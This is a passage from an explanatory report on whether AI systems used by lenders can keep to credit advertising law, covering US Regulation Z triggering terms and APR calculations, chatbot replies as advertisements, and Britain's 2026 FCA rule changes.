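# Can AI Systems Keep to Credit Advertising Law?

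## Credit offers, the law that governs them and the systems that now write them

Credit advertising law governs what a lender may claim and must disclose when it promotes a loan or a credit card. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have such rules, and some specify what a lender must call a rate and how prominently it must print it. For most of the time these rules have existed, people wrote the advertisements. Lenders now also use language models, AI systems that generate text, to write offers and talk with borrowers. Can a lender rely on such a system to follow the rules?

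A credit offer is any message by or for a lender that promotes credit to consumers, such as a billboard or a chatbot's reply that recommends a car loan. A credit offer is not necessarily advertising under the law, and it is unsettled whether the chatbot's reply is.

### Why the law fixes the figures

Few borrowers read a whole credit contract before they choose a lender. They compare a few numbers, usually a rate and a monthly payment, and without rules a lender can choose which numbers to show. For example, a lender might offer $1,000 over twelve monthly payments at 6% "add-on" interest, meaning 6% of the original sum for the full year. The interest comes to $60. But the borrower repays part of the loan every month and on average owes only a little over half of it, so the yearly rate on the money actually owed is about 10.9%. A competitor's loan at 9% a year on the balance owed would cost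 less, even though its advertised rate is higher.

The US Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 to address this sort of confusion. The official text, govinfo's *§ 1601. Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, gives the aim as "a meaningful disclosure of credit terms" that would help consumers compare offers, and Congress expected this to strengthen competition among lenders. The Act's remedy was a common measure, the annual percentage rate. Advertisements must state it even where state or local law allows add-on rates or other ways of quoting, according to the official commentary in *§ 1026.24 Advertising*, the rule for loan advertisements published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance.

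The annual percentage rate (APR) is the yearly cost of credit, including interest and certain fees, as a percentage. The law sets the method for calculating it. Someone who borrows $1,000 for a year and repays it in one sum at the end, with $100 of interest and a $20 loan fee, pays an interest rate of 10% and an APR of 12%. The CFPB's guide for car buyers, *What is the difference between a loan interest rate and the APR?*, tells readers to compare APRs only with other APRs. The finance charge is the same cost in dollars, here $120.

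Under the eCFR's *§ 1026.4 Finance charge*, the current text of the federal regulation, a fee generally counts as a finance charge if the lender imposes it as a condition of the credit, and does not count if a cash buyer would pay it too. A loan fee counts, but an application fee does not if the lender charges it to every applicant, including those it turns down. A credit report fee counts on a car loan, but not on a mortgage if it is genuine and reasonable. So nobody can work out an APR from the wording of an advertisement alone. Whoever calculates it, or writes the software that does, also has to know how the lender charges fees.

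US law also divides credit into closed-end and open-end. Closed-end credit is a loan of a set amount that the borrower repays over a set period, such as a five-year car loan. Open-end credit, such as a credit card, can be drawn on repeatedly. It has its own advertising rule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.16 Advertising*, which overlaps a good deal with the closed-end rule. Both rules forbid a lender to advertise terms it is not prepared to offer, and both contain triggering terms, which are statements that oblige the advertiser to disclose further terms.

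Both rules also require disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, which means understandable and not hidden. *Understanding Regulation Z's Advertising Requirements* (Burns, 2021), a guide by an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a mortgage mailer that gave both the interest rate and the APR at the top of the page. The mailer still broke the law because the lender had printed the interest rate in larger type than the APR.

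### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act sets the general obligations, and Regulation Z, written by the CFPB, fills in the detail, including both advertising rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Regulation Z against car dealers and many lenders that are not banks, while banks answer to their own supervisors, among them the Federal Reserve. The FTC and the CFPB also enforce a much broader ban on deceptive practices. An advertisement can include every disclosure Regulation Z requires and still be deceptive, for instance by promising approval to people the lender will refuse.

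Britain gives most of this work to one body, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises consumer lenders, writes the rules on their promotions and punishes breaches. Its Consumer Duty also requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its schemes for testing AI systems. In the European Union, the main instrument is the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states write into national law and national authorities enforce.

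### How a language model comes to make an offer

Banks already use these systems widely for marketing, though mostly to write content rather than take actions. *AI marketing adoption gap costs financial firms revenue* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey of marketing leaders at US banks and credit unions, which found that 63% of their teams use generative AI to create content. Only 9% use AI agents, which can take actions such as sending a message. These findings call for some caution because the consultancy Cornerstone Advisors produced the survey report with Persado, a company that sells AI marketing software and gains if banks feel they are behind. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 81% of surveyed financial firms adopting AI, but it covers AI in general and is little guide to its use in advertising.

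Drafting is the most conservative use of a model. A marketer asks the model for copy, edits it and passes it to compliance staff, who approve it or send it back. Burns recommends a second review of this kind, with a checklist, for every advertisement before use, and a lender can treat a model's draft like one from an outside agency. If the lender keeps to that practice, someone reads each offer before a borrower does. Slow review puts pressure on the practice. Randall reports that review takes four to six weeks at some institutions, and a tool that writes ten drafts in a minute will not shorten the queue. The survey's sponsors count the delay as lost revenue, and they may well be right, but review is also when staff catch errors such as a missing APR.

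A lender can also have a model write messages in bulk, personalised for each customer or group of customers. The most useful figures here come from retail. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) at Amazon had a model write 150,000 pieces of advertising copy for 10,000 search keywords. Human reviewers accepted 97.21% of them. That rate is probably high enough for retail, but it leaves about 4,200 rejected pieces, of which nearly 600 claimed too much for the product. A lender with the same share of overclaiming across as many messages would have several hundred unlawful or doubtful offers to find.

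The Amazon team found human review so costly and slow that it built an automatic substitute. A lender in the same position will be tempted to approve only the instructions, or a sample of the output, and leave the rest unreviewed. Agents can reduce human review further. Randall describes systems that can send a message, route it through a compliance check and update the customer's record, within limits that compliance and legal staff set in advance. Staff may then review the limits and never see most of the messages.

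When a model answers a borrower live, the lender's staff cannot read the reply first. The lender can run an automatic check before the text appears and read transcripts afterwards. The borrower also steers the conversation. It is natural to ask of a loan, "What would I pay a month?", and the natural short answer is a payment amount, which is a triggering term in a loan advertisement.

It is unclear whether that answer is an advertisement. The CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* defines an advertisement as a commercial message in any medium that directly or indirectly promotes a credit transaction. The official commentary includes internet advertisements and telephone solicitations but excludes direct personal contacts, such as cost estimates for individual consumers and messages about the negotiation of a specific transaction. A chatbot that opens by praising the lender's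 car loans and ends by quoting a payment on one particular car has plausibly moved from advertising to direct personal contact, but the commentary does not specify where that change occurs. The ban on deceptive practices applies whether or not the message is an advertisement.

Bulk and live use both weaken the oldest safeguard, a person who reads the text before it goes out. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, reports that traditional manual oversight does not suit this technology and that errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions.

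### Techniques for keeping a model to the rules

The easiest technique is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A lender can write "always state the APR" there and change it quickly. Models do not always comply, even with rules far simpler than Regulation Z. The Amazon team needed headlines of under 30 characters, but every prompt they first tried produced mostly headlines that were too long. They solved this by generating more drafts than they needed and adding a second step in which a model shortened them to fit. The team used an inexpensive model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and the work dates from 2025, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current systems, though this kind of failure is still worth knowing about.

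Other techniques change the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand offers that lawyers have approved. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring criteria matter because an offer that sells well does not always disclose fully. Developers can also include the text of written rules in the training, so that the model learns to apply them without having to infer them from examples.

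A lender can also leave the model as it is and add other systems around it. A checker is a model or program that judges whether a text breaks a rule, and it can review the model's writing before the borrower sees it. Fixed code is ordinary software that follows set steps and always gives the same result from the same input. It can calculate an APR, insert a disclosure word for word or block a message that lacks one. Systems commonly combine the two. The Amazon system, for example, used fixed code to catch forbidden words and faulty formatting, then had a language model score whatever passed.

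### How often, on which rules, and how anyone would know

Whether AI can keep to credit advertising law is a question of how often a given system breaks a rule, and the answer depends on what one counts. A system that errs in 1% of its messages sends 1,500 faulty messages in a campaign of 150,000. An advertisement that states a monthly payment but omits the downpayment, the repayment terms and the APR can be counted as one faulty message or as three missing disclosures. Two studies can therefore report very different error rates for equally good systems simply because they count errors differently.

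The kind of rule matters at least as much. A detailed rule names a statement and the disclosure that statement requires, so a program can often test for a breach. A general duty sets a standard, such as "not misleading", that takes judgement to apply, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether a sentence meets it. Some breaches can't be found in the advertisement's text. Burns describes a lender that advertised a discounted minimum rate on a home equity line of credit, a form of open-end credit secured by the borrower's house. Staff set up the accounts wrongly and borrowers never received the discount, which a program that read only the advertisement would not have detected.

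Borrowers who never see a required disclosure have little reason to notice that it is missing, so complaints will understate the number of violations, and someone has to look for them. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of true violations found, and human reviewers do not necessarily score well on it. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of their human reviewers' decisions, they judged 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances to be mistakes. The 3% matters more because the reviewers accepted nearly everything. If those rates held across all 150,000 pieces, the reviewers caught roughly 3,000 bad advertisements and let about 4,400 through, a recall of around 40%. Most of those advertisements were merely irrelevant or too narrow, and compliance lawyers might well do better on credit. But the team judged its automatic checker by how often it agreed with human reviewers,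 which was 89.57% of the time, and that measure counts a violation missed by both as a correct decision.

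## What US credit advertising rules require, step by step

For closed-end loans in the United States, section 1026.24 of Regulation Z defines what counts as an advertising violation. It works as a sequence of questions about an advertisement. Much of the practical detail is in the official commentary, which lists short phrases of the kind lenders use and sorts them by whether they require the lender to disclose more. These examples carry legal weight because, under the CFPB's *Introduction* to the commentary, a lender that follows it in good faith is protected from civil liability. The commentary is also about the closest thing in the law to an answer key for developers who want to test a model on these rules.

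### Which credit and which advertisers

The rules apply to credit for personal, family or household purposes, in most cases only up to a dollar limit. Mortgages, other loans secured by real property and private education loans are covered whatever their size. The CFPB's *Agencies announce dollar thresholds for applicability of truth in lending* (2025) gives the limit as $73,400 for 2026. It rises to $76,300 on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US agencies raise consumer credit and lease exemption thresholds* (2026). Because the agencies adjust the limit every year for inflation, a $75,000 personal loan made in December 2026 is exempt, but one made on the same terms a month later is covered. A language model that learned the limit from older text will get such cases wrong unless the lender supplies the current figure.

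The advertising rules apply to anyone who advertises consumer credit, including merchants and home builders who don't lend money themselves. The FTC's older guide, *How to Advertise Consumer Credit & Lease Terms*, also lists manufacturers and real estate brokers. So a car dealer whose chatbot promotes a bank's loans has to follow the rules.

### Five questions about a loan advertisement

The first step is to check whether the advertised terms are actually available. The CFPB gives the example that a lender may not advertise a very low APR that no borrower could get at any time. The lender can still advertise a rate that lasts for a month or one that starts next spring.

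The next step is to check whether the advertisement gives a rate. If it does, the rate must appear as an "annual percentage rate" or "APR". The lender may also show the simple annual or periodic rate at which interest accrues on the unpaid balance, as long as it is no more conspicuous than the APR. On a home loan, only the simple annual rate may accompany the APR. A lower figure, such as an "effective" or "qualifying" rate, may not appear. If the APR can rise after the borrower signs, the advertisement must state this, but it need not state by how much. A higher rate for late payment does not count as a rise.

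The third question is whether the advertisement contains a triggering term. Closed-end credit has four, and the commentary gives examples of wording that counts as a triggering term and wording that doesn't.

| Triggering term | Obliges the lender to disclose more | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or percentage of a downpayment | "Only 5% down"; "80 percent financing available" | "No downpayment" |
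| Number of payments or period of repayment | "48-month payment terms"; "30-year mortgage" | "Take years to repay"; "pay weekly" |
| Amount of any payment | "$25 weekly"; "$1,200 balance payable in 10 equal installments" | "Monthly payments to suit your needs" |
| Amount of any finance charge | "$2 monthly carrying charge"; "$50,000 mortgages, 2 points to the borrower" | "No closing costs"; a statement of the APR |

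Some of these are easy to miss. "30-year mortgage" gives a repayment period, so a writer who uses it even as a product name has to add the other terms. The rule also covers any triggering term that a reader can readily work out from the advertisement. "80 percent financing available" implies a 20% downpayment without stating it, and "2 points" in the last row means 2% of the loan, a charge of $1,000. A search for the word "down" would miss the 80 percent example and wrongly flag "no downpayment", which triggers nothing because the buyer pays nothing up front.

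If a triggering term appears, the fourth question is whether the advertisement also gives the other terms the rule requires. Even one triggering term obliges the lender to state the downpayment, the terms of repayment and the APR, where they apply to the loan, and to say if the APR may rise. The repayment terms must cover the whole life of the loan, so an advertisement cannot give only the low payments of the first year. If the regular payments will leave a large sum due at the end, known as a balloon payment, the advertisement must state its amount and timing close to the regular payment and just as prominently.

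Lenders have some freedom in how they word these terms. "10% cash required from buyer" is enough for the downpayment, and "48 monthly payments of $27.83 per $1,000 borrowed" is enough for the repayment terms. A lender that offers many combinations of terms can use typical examples, if it labels them as examples, makes each one complete and uses terms it actually offers customers.

Burns describes a bank that broke two of these requirements on one web page. When staff updated the site, they gave the current interest rate for a consumer loan without the APR. They also mentioned a repayment period of up to two years without the further terms it triggers. The bank had not intended to put rates or triggering terms on its loan pages. An outside auditor had already found a similar fault on the page for another loan, but managers corrected that page without checking the rest. A language model told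 to write helpful, specific copy could easily make the same mistake as the staff, since a repayment period is a helpful detail in a loan description.

The last step is to check whether the disclosures are clear and conspicuous. For a car loan or personal loan, the commentary sets no type size or position on the page, and a price tag can have some of the terms on the back if the customer has access to both sides. Radio and television advertisers can instead give the APR, say whether it may rise, and provide a toll-free number for the remaining terms. The text of the rule limits this option to those two media, so a lender should not assume that a telephone voice bot can use it.

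### Extra rules for home loans

Home loan advertisements must meet stricter rules on layout, except on radio and television. If the advertisement gives a simple annual interest rate and the rate will change during the loan, it must show each rate, how long each one applies and the APR. If it gives a payment, it must show every payment that will apply and for how long. For example, a lender might offer $300,000 over 30 years at $600 a month for six months, then $1,500 a month, with a balloon payment of $30,000 at the end. An advertisement that mentions the $600 must also give the $1,500 and the $30,000, say when each applies, and show them close to the $600 and just as prominently.

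The CFPB explains both standards in terms of type size and position. Disclosures in the same type size as the advertised rate or payment count as equally prominent. Disclosures immediately beside, above or below it count as close, but footnotes do not. If the advertised payment on a first mortgage leaves out taxes and insurance, the advertisement must also say so prominently and close to the payment, though this warning may be in smaller type.

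Advertised figures for a variable-rate loan must use a reasonably current index. The index is a market rate that changes over time, and the lender adds a fixed margin to it to set the loan's rate. For direct mail, the index must have been in effect within 60 days before mailing, and for email, within 30 days before sending. For a website, the test applies when the public views the page, so a page that was correct when posted can later break the rule if no one updates it. Burns reports that examiners cited one institution for using an April index for a loan made in December.

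The rules ban some claims and set conditions on others. A for-profit mortgage broker may not call its staff "counselors". A lender may not suggest that a government body endorses an ordinary loan. It may call a rate "fixed" when the rate will later vary, but only if it states the fixed period beside each use of the word and meets further conditions. It may not advertise "Wipe-Out Personal Debts!", but it may truthfully state that the loan may consolidate debts. "Save $300 per month on a $300,000 loan" counts as a comparison with the customer's present payment, so the advertisement has to show the payments over the full term. An advertisement also may not give some of the triggering terms or disclosures only in a foreign language and others only in English. A chatbot that greets a customer in Spanish, quotes an initial payment and then adds an English disclosure could well break that rule,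 if the conversation counts as an advertisement.

An electronic advertisement can put the disclosures in one clear table instead of repeating them. Wherever a triggering term appears outside the table, the advertisement must then direct the reader to the table, for instance with a link. The table has to cover a representative range of amounts, including the higher-priced goods or larger loans that the advertiser commonly offers. For electronic home loan advertisements, the table also satisfies the rules on prominence and proximity. This option suits a chatbot because a reply with a link is much shorter than one with a full set of terms. But the rule treats the table and the triggering term as parts of a single advertisement, and its text doesn't establish whether a chat window and a separate web page count as one advertisement.

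### Credit cards and other open-end credit

Someone who applies the loan rule to credit cards will make mistakes, because in open-end advertising the APR can be a triggering term, and so can a negative statement. The CFPB gives "12 percent Annual Percentage Rate" and "no annual membership fee" as examples. A card issuer that advertises either one must state the APR (and, if the rate is variable, that it may vary), any membership fee, and any minimum, transaction or similar charge that is part of the finance charge.

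The phrase "no closing costs" triggers no disclosures in an ad for a closed-end mortgage, but in an ad for a home equity line of credit it requires the lender to state the fees for opening the plan, the APR and the highest APR that could apply. If the borrower might have to pay even a fee for recording the documents, using the phrase for the credit line is unlawful. "Low fees" does not trigger disclosure, although it is vaguer and arguably less useful to the borrower. So nobody can judge "no closing costs" without knowing which product it describes, and an instruction written for mortgage ads will give the wrong result if a marketer reuses it for credit lines.

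Among claims about timing, "No interest charges until May" is a triggering term, but "Charge it - you won't be billed until May" is not, because the lender does not have to disclose the date of the first bill when it opens the account. If a store promotes a sofa on its own credit card at $25 a month, it must also state the total of payments and the time needed to repay at $25 a month, both as prominently as the $25.

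A card advertisement that offers new customers a temporary low rate must put the word "introductory" or "intro" right beside that rate every time it appears. It must also give the end date and the later rate in a prominent place close to the first mention of the low rate. If the later rate depends on the customer's credit record, the advertisement may give a range, such as 9.99% to 17.99%.

The other promotion is deferred interest, where interest builds up from the day of purchase and the lender waives it only if the customer pays off the balance in time. An advertisement that uses "no interest" must add "if paid in full" and the period, as in "no interest if paid in full within 6 months". A model that shortens this to "six months interest-free" removes the condition, and a customer who still owes $50 when the period ends may face interest on the whole purchase.

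### A $12,000 loan, worked through

Suppose a lender offers $12,000 at 15% interest, repaid in 48 equal monthly payments, and wants to advertise it as "$334 a month". The payment on a loan of L dollars at a monthly rate i over n months is:

payment = L × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

Here L is 12,000, n is 48 and i is 0.15 ÷ 12, or 0.0125. The monthly payment is therefore 150 ÷ 0.44914, or $333.97. That is $27.83 for each $1,000 borrowed, the same as in the commentary's example, which may well be based on a 15% loan. Over four years the borrower pays $16,030.56, of which $4,030.56 is interest. If the lender charges no fees, the APR is 15%.

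Now suppose that the lender keeps a 3% fee out of the money it pays over. The borrower still owes $12,000 under the contract and still pays $333.97 a month, but receives only $11,640. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*, the APR relates the amount and timing of what the borrower receives to the amount and timing of what the borrower pays. The calculation therefore has to start from $11,640, and the APR is twelve times the monthly rate i that solves:

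11,640 = 333.97 × (1 − (1 + i)⁻⁴⁸) ÷ i

No simple formula gives i directly, so software tries values until the two sides match. The result is about 0.013903 a month, so the APR is 16.68%, or 16.7% after rounding.

The CFPB's *Appendix J to Part 1026* describes the underlying actuarial method month by month. In the first month the $11,640 accrues a finance charge of $161.83, the borrower pays $333.97, and the balance falls to $11,467.86. With the right rate, the balance reaches zero at the 48th payment. At 15% it would reach zero sooner, and the borrower would have overpaid by about $650 by the 48th payment. Regulation Z also permits a second method, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22* confirms that both give the same APR when payments fall at equal intervals, as they do here.

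The law allows small errors in an APR. For an ordinary closed-end loan, the margin is one-eighth of a percentage point, according to an official comment quoted by rcooper (2014) in *Mortgage APR Accuracy*, a compliance forum thread. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14* sets the same margin for open-end credit, so a lender may state an exact rate of 14.33333% as 14.3% but not as 14.2%. "15% APR" for the loan with the fee is off by nearly 1.7 percentage points, more than thirteen times the margin, so it is false even though 15% is the interest rate in the contract.

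The payment and APR also depend on how the lender charges the fee. If the lender pays out the full $12,000 and adds the $360 fee to the debt, the payment becomes $343.99 and the APR about 16.6%. So a marketer who knows only the 15% rate, 3% fee and 48-month term does not have enough information to write the advertisement.

With the fee withheld, a lawful version of "$334 a month" could read as follows.

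| Line of the advertisement | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "Example:" | The lender also offers other amounts and periods, so it must label this one as an example, and the terms must be representative. |
| "Borrow $12,000 and pay $333.97 a month" | The payment is the triggering term. The exact figure avoids any argument over rounding. |
| "for 48 months." | With the payment, this gives the terms of repayment over the whole loan. |
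| "16.7% APR." | The advertisement must state the APR and use that term. |
| "We deduct a $360 fee, so you receive $11,640." | Section 1026.24 does not require this line, but without it "borrow $12,000" could mislead. |

The advertisement needs no downpayment line because that triggering term applies only when a seller finances a purchase, and this is a cash loan. It needs no warning that the APR may rise because the contract fixes the rate, though an advertisement for a variable-rate loan would need one. The lender could also print "15% interest rate" beside the APR, as long as the type is no more conspicuous than the APR's. Stating the fee triggers further disclosures because the fee is part of the finance charge, but the advertisement already contains them.

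### Is a chatbot's reply an advertisement?

A live reply has to look like that if it announces credit "generally to prospective customers", in the CFPB's words, but not if it is a direct personal contact, which is exempt. Under the commentary, letters sent as part of an organised solicitation are advertisements, and so is a note on a checking account statement that offers car loans at a stated APR. Personalised emails that a model writes to thousands of customers are close to both, so a lender should treat them as advertisements. It should do the same when a chatbot interrupts a question about a checking account to promote a new loan. A message that encourages a customer to use an existing credit card in different ways is not an advertisement.

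A borrower might instead give the chatbot a loan amount, a period and a credit score and ask for the monthly payment. The reply is a cost estimate for an individual consumer, which the commentary lists among the exclusions, so on the current text it is probably not an advertisement. The phrase "direct personal contact" could be read to require a person on both sides. But the exclusion covers written estimates and follow-up letters, which lenders have long produced from templates, and its purpose seems to be to separate individual dealings from mass promotion.

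The difficult case is a general question, such as "What do your car loans cost?", that gets the same answer whoever asks it. A separate rule for spoken answers, the CFPB's *§ 1026.26 Use of annual percentage rate in oral disclosures*, requires a lender asked about the cost of a loan to give the APR, or the APR of a sample transaction if it can't yet determine the real one. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.26* adds that information a lender volunteers to prospective customers in general, as in a telephone solicitation, may be advertising. This distinction between volunteering information and answering a question suggests that an answer to a direct question falls outside the advertising rules.

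That line leaves a gap for typed conversations, because the rule on answers covers only oral ones. If a typed answer is not an advertisement either, a chatbot could quote a misleading add-on rate in writing without breaking either rule, though the same words spoken on the telephone would be unlawful. The general ban on deception would still apply. A regulator could close the gap by treating stock answers as general announcements, which the definition is broad enough to allow. The CFPB's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) warns lenders that they may be liable when a chatbot fails to meet legal requirements, but it doesn't resolve the matter because it expressly does not interpret any regulation.

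A cautious lender can have its text chatbot follow the advertising rules in every reply, which adds a few sentences. A voice bot that recites a complete advertisement when asked about cost might say more than the rule on spoken answers allows. Read literally, section 1026.26 says that a lender that can determine the APR may state only that rate and the simple or periodic rate applied to the unpaid balance, which excludes a monthly payment. The lender may add other cost information only when it has to use a sample transaction instead.

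### What a program can settle from the text, and what it can't

A program that knows the type of credit can check many of the requirements from the advertisement's words alone. It can check whether a rate carries the term "APR", whether a payment amount appears without a repayment period, and whether "if paid in full" accompanies "no interest". Fixed code can handle the plain cases. "80 percent financing available" requires some inference from the text, which is a reason to use a language model. To check type size and position on a home loan advertisement, the program also needs the finished layout.

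Other requirements depend on facts that only the lender has, such as whether anyone can actually get the advertised rate, whether it may rise later, whether a balloon payment is due, whether the index is current and whether the APR is correct. Take the advertisement "Borrow $12,000, 48 monthly payments of $333.97, 15% APR" for the loan with the withheld fee. It contains a payment, a period and a correctly labelled APR, and a program that recalculates the rate from the other figures will get 15%. The advertisement would pass every test of its text despite being false. Even a more capable language model would need the lender's record of the $360 fee to catch the error.

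Fewer requirements need judgement. Disclosures must be in a reasonably understandable form. An advertisement for a home equity line may not call it "free money" or use a "similarly misleading term", and anyone applying the rule must decide which terms are similar. An example loan must be representative. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is an advertisement at all also takes judgement.

The commentary reduces the need for judgement by listing arrangements that always pass, such as disclosures in the same type size as the payment. A program can check for these, but failing the check doesn't prove that an advertisement breaks the rule. If a mortgage advertisement shows the first payment in 12-point type and the later payments in 11-point, it doesn't qualify for automatic approval. The payments may still be equally prominent, perhaps because the later ones are in bold, so a person has to look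 at the page and decide.

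## British and European rules, and Britain's turn from detailed rules to general duties

Chapter 3 of the Consumer Credit sourcebook (CONC), part of the FCA's rulebook, governs how British lenders advertise. It contains detailed rules about particular figures and phrases, and a general rule that everything a lender communicates must be clear, fair and not misleading. In November 2026 the FCA deleted some of the detailed rules because it expects general duties to protect borrowers as well as those rules did. In the same week, a European directive with new detailed rules began to apply.

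The detailed rules cover financial promotions, which British law defines as invitations or inducements, made in the course of business, to take up a financial product. The general rule also covers a lender's other communications with customers. A British lender therefore gains less than an American one from arguing that its chatbot's reply is not an advertisement.

### What an advertisement has to include

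For credit that isn't secured on land, stating a cost is the main trigger for disclosure. Under the FCA's *CONC 3.5 Financial promotions about credit agreements not secured on land*, an advertisement that gives an interest rate or an amount relating to the cost of credit must include a representative example, which is a worked set of terms, and usually a postal address (rule 3.5.3R). A daily rate counts, and so does a fee or a repayment that includes interest. The phrase "48-month payment terms" is enough to trigger disclosure in the United States, but it doesn't trigger an example in Britain because it isn't a cost. An advertisement that relates only to credit at 0% APR doesn't need an example either.

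Rule 3.5.5R requires the example to give the interest rate, any other charges, the amount of credit, the representative APR, the length of the agreement, the amount of each repayment and the total payable. If the credit pays for specific goods, the example must also give the cash price and any deposit. A credit card has no fixed duration, so its example can omit the length, the repayments and the total. All the items must appear together and with equal prominence, accompanied by the words "representative example".

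The representative APR is a rate that the lender reasonably expects at least 51% of the resulting agreements to be at or below. The FCA's *CONC 3* (2026), a consultation paper on these rules, gives the example of a card issuer that charges 70% of its customers an APR of 29% and the rest 49%. Its representative APR is 29%. The figure depends on the lender's forecast of who will apply, so a program can't verify it from the text of the advertisement.

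Some advertisements must give the representative APR even if they mention no cost. Rule 3.5.7R requires it where the advertisement suggests that people with restricted access to credit can borrow ("poor credit accepted"), makes a favourable comparison ("best rates") or offers an incentive to apply. Gifts and discounts are incentives, and a promise of a fast decision may be one, depending on context. Even a trading name or web address can trigger the rule.

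Under these rules, a more promotional advertisement can have less to disclose. "Loans at 19.9% APR representative" gives a rate, so it needs the full example. But if the lender adds "best rates", rule 3.5.7R makes the APR compulsory, and an advertisement whose only cost figure is a compulsory representative APR needs no example. A language model that reasons from the purpose of the rules could easily conclude that the more promotional version must disclose more.

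The British APR is also a different number from the American one, because the formula compounds the monthly rate i over the year instead of multiplying it by twelve:

APR = (1 + i)¹² − 1

The $12,000 loan with the withheld fee has an APR of 16.7% in the United States but would have an APR of 18.0% in Britain. The gap is much wider for short loans. The FCA describes a £100 loan for 30 days with £24 of interest, which has a British APR of about 1,270%. Without compounding, the APR would be 292%. The permitted error also differs, and a British advertisement may overstate the APR by up to one percentage point but understate it by only 0.1 points.

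Finally, rule 3.5.12R, as it stood before the November changes, restricted certain expressions. A lender could use "interest free" only if the customer paid no more in total than the cash price, and "no deposit" only if the customer paid nothing in advance. "Gift" was unlawful if a condition might require the customer to return the item or repay the credit. "Overdraft" could describe only an arrangement to overdraw a current account. An advertisement could not quote a "weekly equivalent" of the repayments unless the customer paid weekly.

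### A sofa advertisement, worked through

Suppose a shop sells a £1,200 sofa on credit over 24 equal monthly payments, at 1.5% interest a month with no fees. Its draft advertisement reads "Your new sofa for £13.83 a week. No deposit. Decision in minutes."

The monthly payment is £59.91, and £13.83 is a year of those payments divided by 52. Because the customer pays monthly, the old rule 3.5.12R banned the weekly figure. "No deposit" was acceptable because the shop takes nothing in advance. The payment includes interest, so the shop needs a representative example, and "Decision in minutes" is probably an incentive, which would make the APR compulsory in any case. Under the rules as they stood until November, a compliant version could have read:

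"Your new sofa for £59.91 a month. No deposit. Decision in minutes. Representative example: cash price £1,200. Deposit £0. Total amount of credit £1,200. 24 monthly repayments of £59.91. Interest rate 19.6% a year (fixed). Total amount payable £1,437.84. Representative 19.6% APR."

The shop also has to give its name and address. The example must be at least as prominent as the payment and the promise of a quick decision, though it is several times as long as the rest of the advertisement. This length is awkward on a phone and worse on radio. Radiocentre, the industry body for commercial radio, found in tests that few listeners remembered the important figures. Its research also indicated that simpler wording could raise recall by as much as three or four times. Radio stations have a commercial interest in shorter disclosures, but their complaint that listeners don't take in the long ones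 is plausible.

### What the FCA removed

In April 2026 the FCA proposed, in consultation CP26/15, to delete parts of CONC 3 and rely on the Consumer Duty instead. Under the Duty, which came into force in July 2023, firms' communications must meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Firms must tailor messages to the intended audience, including vulnerable customers, and test whether they work. They must also act in good faith and avoid causing foreseeable harm.

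The FCA reasoned that many older provisions now duplicated these duties or no longer suited the way people borrow. It had taken the provisions over in 2014 from regulations made in 2010 and had changed them little since. Besides the restricted expressions, the proposed deletions included the definition of "prominent", a rule that comparisons must be fair and balanced, and a requirement for plain and intelligible language. The FCA stressed that the conduct these rules were meant to prevent would remain unacceptable.

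It proposed to keep the general rule that communications must be clear, fair and not misleading, because consumers can sue over some breaches of CONC but not over a breach of the Duty. If the specific rule on "interest free" is deleted, a borrower misled by that phrase can no longer base a claim on that rule and has to argue that the advertisement as a whole was unclear, unfair or misleading.

UK Finance responded to the consultation on behalf of almost 300 banks and other firms (*Response to CP26/15*, 2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which resolves individual complaints against financial businesses, also responded. The loss of specific rights to sue matters less because the ombudsman can settle a complaint on what is fair and reasonable without a court case.

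The FCA published its decision in policy statement PS26/24 on 20 November 2026, and most of the changes took effect three days later. According to Business Quarter's *FCA simplifies rules for consumer credit advertising* (2026), the FCA removed provisions on "certain advertising terminology", which almost certainly means the restricted expressions. It also deleted the section on credit secured on land, which matters little in practice because such loans usually fall under the separate mortgage rules.

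Two other changes affect what an advertisement must contain. A lender whose advertised APR applies to every customer no longer has to call it "representative". Until 23 February 2027, an advertisement must mention security, meaning property or a guarantee that backs the loan, if the lender may require it. From that date, it must do so only if the lender requires security or is likely to. The FCA had proposed to go further by dropping the requirement wherever security depended on the customer's circumstances.

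The November changes left the rules on APRs and representative examples largely in place. The sofa shop may now be able to advertise "£13.83 a week" if the whole advertisement makes the monthly payments clear, but it still needs to include the representative example.

### Does the APR help borrowers?

The same consultation opened a discussion of whether advertisements should have to show an APR at all. Critics point mainly to small, short loans, where a borrower who sees 1,270% may not realise that the charge is £24. Some lenders avoid the market because such figures look bad. Fair4All Finance, a financial inclusion body, called the APR potentially misleading for these loans, and the consumer group Fairer Finance wanted short-term lenders to have more freedom in how they show costs. Large fees also distort the figure. One credit card charges 29.4% interest and a £650 annual fee, which gives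 it a representative APR of 688.5%, although many of its customers clear their balance every month and pay no interest.

In focus groups that the FCA commissioned from the consultancy PwC in 2025, few participants could explain what an APR was, and most confused it with the interest rate. They still used it as a quick guide to whether a loan was expensive. That is roughly its purpose in law, so the misunderstanding may do less harm than it appears to.

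The stronger evidence comes from the FCA's online experiment with about 15,000 adults, chosen to represent the British population. Each participant compared three pairs of credit products and tried to pick the product in each pair with the lower total cost. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six displays. The control group saw the APR and the length of the loan. Four groups saw something in addition to the APR, such as the total amount repayable or an explanation. The sixth group saw a different measure for each product, for instance an APR for one and repayment amounts for the other.

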